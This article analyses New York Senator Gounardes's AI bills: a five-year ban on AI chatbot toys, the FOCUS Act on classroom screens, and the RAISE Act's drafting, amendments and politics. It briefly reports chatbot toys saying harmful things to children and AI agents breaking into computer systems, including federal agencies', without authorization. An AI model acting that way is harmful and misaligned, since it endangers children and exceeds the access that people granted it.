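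When the Senate passed his moratorium on AI chatbot toys, Gounardes compared the toys to Talky Tina, a sinister doll in a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone* (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, 2026). Hochul signed the bill on November 24, 2026, and said that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). Her office also cited a consumer watchdog's tests of toys sold for ages three to 12. The attorney general enforces penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years*, 2026). The ban starts 90 days after the signing, too late for the holiday shopping season.

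The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes moratoriums and prefers a study, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). A New York task force will also study the toys' effects on child development while the ban runs, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* explains. The disagreement is about whether companies can keep selling the toys in the meantime. Children lose little by waiting, since they have plenty of other toys. But chatbots change quickly, so tests of a doll sold in 2026 may reveal little about one a company wants to sell in 2031.

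The ban doesn't stop a child from talking to a chatbot on a phone. A separate law that Hochul signed in October prohibits companies from offering minors certain unsafe chatbot features.

### Screens and AI in schools

Gounardes introduced the FOCUS Act (Fostering Optimal Classroom Use of Screens) on August 19, 2026. It would regulate schools as well as companies. Press reports excerpted by Gounardes describe limits that vary by grade. Instruction would generally be screen-free through fifth grade. Students in grades six to eight would use shared computers, and high school students could have their own school-issued device if a parent agreed. Families could ask for a paper alternative whenever a lesson didn't need a screen.

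School-issued devices would have to be free of social media, games, chatbots and generative AI. This goes further than New York City's September 2026 guidelines, which ban generative AI in public schools only through eighth grade. Gounardes called the guidelines a great start. He has also written that schools should prepare young people to use technology well, which is harder to reconcile with keeping generative AI off high school students' school-issued laptops.

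Companies would have to register with the attorney general before offering products to a school district, and show that at least one independent study had found that the product improved students' academic performance. Gounardes argues that schools bought devices and software "without ever asking" whether they work. The rule would put the burden of proof on the seller, but it could also make new products harder to test. Developers would need a study before they could offer a product to a New York district, so they would probably have to run the first classroom trials in other states or in private schools.

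Gounardes introduced the bill after the regular session had ended, and he will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

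## The RAISE Act and his case for frontier AI safety rules

The RAISE Act requires the large companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to publish plans for preventing disasters, follow those plans and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text leaves out the toughest part of the bill Gounardes got through the Senate in June 2025, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

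### Who wrote the bill

Alex Bores, a Democrat from Manhattan who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, wrote the first drafts. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry for almost a decade. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, he says that he wrote a draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major AI developers, who returned it with edits. He wrote another in December and got more edits. The sponsors published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June.

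Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27, 2025, seven months after that first draft. He later told TechCrunch that he had designed the bill to avoid chilling innovation among startups and academic researchers. Critics had often raised that concern about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Both accounts could be right, since a Senate sponsor can shape a bill before introducing it and through later amendments. But Bores's account is much more detailed, and he seems to deserve most of the credit for the original text.

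There seems to be no published account of how Bores and Gounardes came to work together, but Gounardes was a sensible choice. He had sponsored the SAFE for Kids Act the year before despite heavy industry lobbying, and he was in the majority in the Senate, where Bores had no vote. The Senate co-sponsors listed by BillTrack50 include Tony Palumbo, a Republican, and Shelley Mayer, who is now in line to lead the Senate.

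### Three versions of the text

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final law, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Same thresholds | Strictest duties apply above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Yes | No | No, but the plan must describe the use of outside assessors |
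| Employee protections | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, for a narrower range of incidents |
| New enforcement office | No | No | Yes |
| Penalties | Civil penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The bill's text shows that the sponsors dropped the outside audits and a section on employees' rights before the bill reached the governor. The March version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the section on employees' rights, and its rules on what companies may black out mention audit reports. The Senate's June text has neither. Published summaries disagree about the audits. The law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish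 reporting requirements* (2025) lists a yearly review of the safety plan but no outside audit. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* both describe outside review as part of the bill that passed in June 2025.

One reasonable argument against the audits was that there were too few qualified AI auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. Industry witnesses said this at a January 2026 Senate hearing on a different bill, about discrimination by AI systems. One witness argued in the New York State Senate's *Hearing Report* (2026) that without standards, companies would feel pressure to hire auditors who gave them favorable results. The shortage of auditors is probably at least as bad for frontier models. But without an audit, the state depends heavily on what a company reports about itself,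 and employees are among the few people who could contradict it.

The release ban stayed in the bill until the governor's negotiations. Under the June bill, a company could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for a major disaster. If a company's own tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and that users could easily get around its safeguards, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. The final law instead requires the company to publish how it assesses and handles such risks, and to follow what it published. If the company's plan permits the release, the RAISE Act gives the state no obvious way to stop it.

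The final law also covers companies differently. A startup that spent $150 million training a frontier model and earned $40 million a year would have had to follow all the June bill's rules. Now it would escape the strictest ones. This protects young companies with little revenue, as Gounardes said he wanted, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. (The June bill also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.)

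The final law is tougher than the June bill in a few respects. It copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, compared with 100 in the June bill. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer's *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (2026), it also covers models that a company uses only internally. And it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, that can write new transparency rules and must report on AI safety every year.

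The fines fell by 90%. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, the maximum for a repeat violation is about 0.6% of a year's sales, down from about 6% under the June bill. The largest developers earn many times more, so a $3 million fine is unlikely to change a decision about a major product, though bad publicity or the prospect of a stricter law might.

Hochul gave her reason in a memorandum when she signed the bill, saying that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Gounardes introduced the agreed chapter amendment on January 8, 2026 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It repealed the original article and replaced it with one based largely on SB 53, the frontier AI law that California had passed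 in September 2025. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

### Why he thinks the law is needed

Gounardes begins his case with expert warnings about AI. His office's statement on the June vote, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2025), cites the International AI Safety Report, whose advisory panel represented 30 countries. The report warned that near-future AI systems might help people carry out hacking or biological attacks, and that society might lose control of them. The statement also cites OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and was "on the cusp" of helping novices.

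OpenAI's finding is the more persuasive of the two because it concerns an actual model and comes from a company with a lot to lose from alarming its customers. Neither source shows how likely a catastrophe is, and Gounardes doesn't estimate it. The hacking risk has become less speculative since then. By October 2026, AI agents had broken into computer systems without authorization in a string of incidents, some at federal agencies, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). A break-in is far less serious than mass casualties, but a system that can enter a government network might also be able to enter a hospital's or a power company's.

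Gounardes argues that companies' promises aren't enough. Many large developers had already committed to writing safety plans, but nothing required them to keep those commitments. A company that spends months testing a model can lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to cut corners even if its managers would prefer that everyone were careful. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that Bores made the same case on television, saying that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law".

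That description understated the June bill, whose release ban went further than holding companies to their word. It fits the final law better. The law's obvious weakness is that a company can make its safety plan less strict as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company under pressure from competitors can therefore still abandon a promise, though the law makes it harder to do so quietly.

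Gounardes also says there isn't much time. His statements repeatedly quote a report warning that the chance to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely". Bores argued more concretely that legislators waited 10 to 20 years to regulate social media and then had to attach rules to products people already used every day. Gounardes spent much of 2023 and 2024 working on such rules for social media. The comparison supports acting early, though early rules are more likely to be wrong because legislators know less when they write them.

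Finally, Gounardes argues that a safety plan is an ordinary thing to ask of a company with a dangerous product. On the day the Senate passed the bill, he asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car "with no seatbelt or airbags". The analogy works as an answer to people who consider any AI safety rule extreme, but it is weaker as a description of the law. Regulators can specify what a seatbelt must do because engineers have tested seatbelts in crashes for decades, while the RAISE Act lets each developer choose its own methods. An emergency plan at a chemical plant would be a closer comparison.

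### Vague standards and executive power

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that the June bill did not define an "unreasonable risk". The bill gave no examples or probability thresholds, so the attorney general would in practice decide which models were too dangerous. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company that has generally supported regulation, also called some key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

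In August 2025 Gounardes and Bores said the related claim that developers couldn't follow such rules "was always a lie" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, 2025). They cited as proof that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers had just agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI.

The European code is good evidence that large companies can write safety plans and operate under them. It doesn't resolve the complaint about vagueness, because a company could follow the code fully and still not know what New York's attorney general would consider unreasonable. A better reply would have been that American courts regularly decide what counts as unreasonable risk in negligence cases. But those cases usually come after an injury and draw on an industry's established practice. Frontier AI has little established practice, and the bill would have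 required a judgment before anyone was hurt.

The chapter amendment settled most of this dispute by removing the ban. It did less to address Reason's objection to unelected executive officials making AI policy, since the new office can add requirements through regulation.

### One national standard or fifty

Business groups argue that state laws would make AI companies follow dozens of conflicting rules. Bores partly agrees. He told Tech Brew that a federal law would be the best solution for many issues, and that having 50 different sets of rules forever would be bad. In the meantime, he said, states can try things and Congress can copy what works. He would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

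When California enacted SB 53, Gounardes and Bores replied in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) that, with no federal action, California and New York could together create a "de facto national standard". That is plausible, given the size of the two states' markets.

That reply was less convincing for the bill then on Hochul's desk, which banned some releases that California allowed and set much higher fines. New York gave up those differences, so the two states now come close to a common standard. In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins and Singer found that New York had copied much of California's text. The main remaining differences are manageable. For example, a developer has 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and 15 days in California, so it can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

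When the New York City Council considered its own AI bills in October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce urged it to ask whether the bills were necessary now that the state had the RAISE Act. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, also repeated the warning about a patchwork, this time of city rules on top of state ones.

### The threat of federal preemption

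Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws with federal law, but attempts to do so failed twice in 2025. In December, President Trump announced an executive order against state AI rules. Before Hochul had signed their bill, Gounardes and Bores said in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025) that the order would let technology companies make huge profits with "zero consideration" for the risks, and that states had to fight back.

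The sponsors gave a political answer to a partly legal question. New York's legal position is fairly good. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the administration can do little without Congress, and that the Federal Communications Commission, which the order directed to consider a national disclosure standard, probably has no authority to override state AI laws. The RAISE Act also allows New York to accept a federal standard as equivalent to its own, so companies could then satisfy the state by following the federal rule. But if Congress passes a preemption law, the sponsors' objections to Trump's motives won't protect the RAISE Act.

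### A victory in 2025 and a defeat in 2026

When Hochul signed the bill, Gounardes called it "an enormous win". The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) says he and Bores succeeded even though technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. It doesn't mention that the release ban was dropped. It also says the law "increases fines" to $3 million for repeat violations, which is more than under California's law but less than the $30 million in the sponsors' own bill.

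Ten months later, on October 5, 2026, Gounardes gave the New York City Council a different account, saying that AI companies had defeated the stronger version of the RAISE Act. The ten-hour hearing on the risks of AI included 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at those companies. One of them, the former Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon, said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path.

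Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, by contrast, said that their systems were already improving people's lives and that the companies were intensely focused on safety, according to the Associated Press' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). That doesn't directly answer a charge about lobbying, since a company can care about safety and still oppose a particular bill, perhaps because it considers the definitions unclear, as Clark did.

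Gounardes's two statements are compatible. New York got a law with an enforcement office and a shorter reporting deadline than California's, but the stronger version lost. A sponsor also has good reasons to praise a governor's compromise on signing day and to stress its gaps when another legislature is considering new rules.

His claim about who defeated the stronger version is harder to assess. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that many people saw the move to California's text as a concession to the industry, and they think Hochul probably chose it because it was less likely to provoke a backlash. In her memorandum, Hochul gave a different reason, the bill's lack of specificity, which was a real problem. The industry was also divided. Bores said some venture capital firms and New York startups supported the bill, while other investors and trade groups lobbied against it. Leading the Future,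 a $100 million political fund backed by venture capitalists and AI companies, made Bores's congressional campaign its first target.

The sponsors had also made some of the cuts themselves, removing the audits and employee protections in the spring of 2025 after developers sent in several rounds of edits. They may have had to do this to pass anything. Industry pressure probably explains much of what the RAISE Act lost, but Hochul, Bores and Gounardes decided what to cut.

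### The training data bill

Gounardes and Bores have also worked on the AI Training Data Transparency Act, which would require developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) to publish information about the data they use to train their models. This could help writers and artists find out whether a company had used their work, a question the RAISE Act doesn't address.

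As of December 2026, there were no reports that the bill had been signed. Unless it passes both houses by the end of the year, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.
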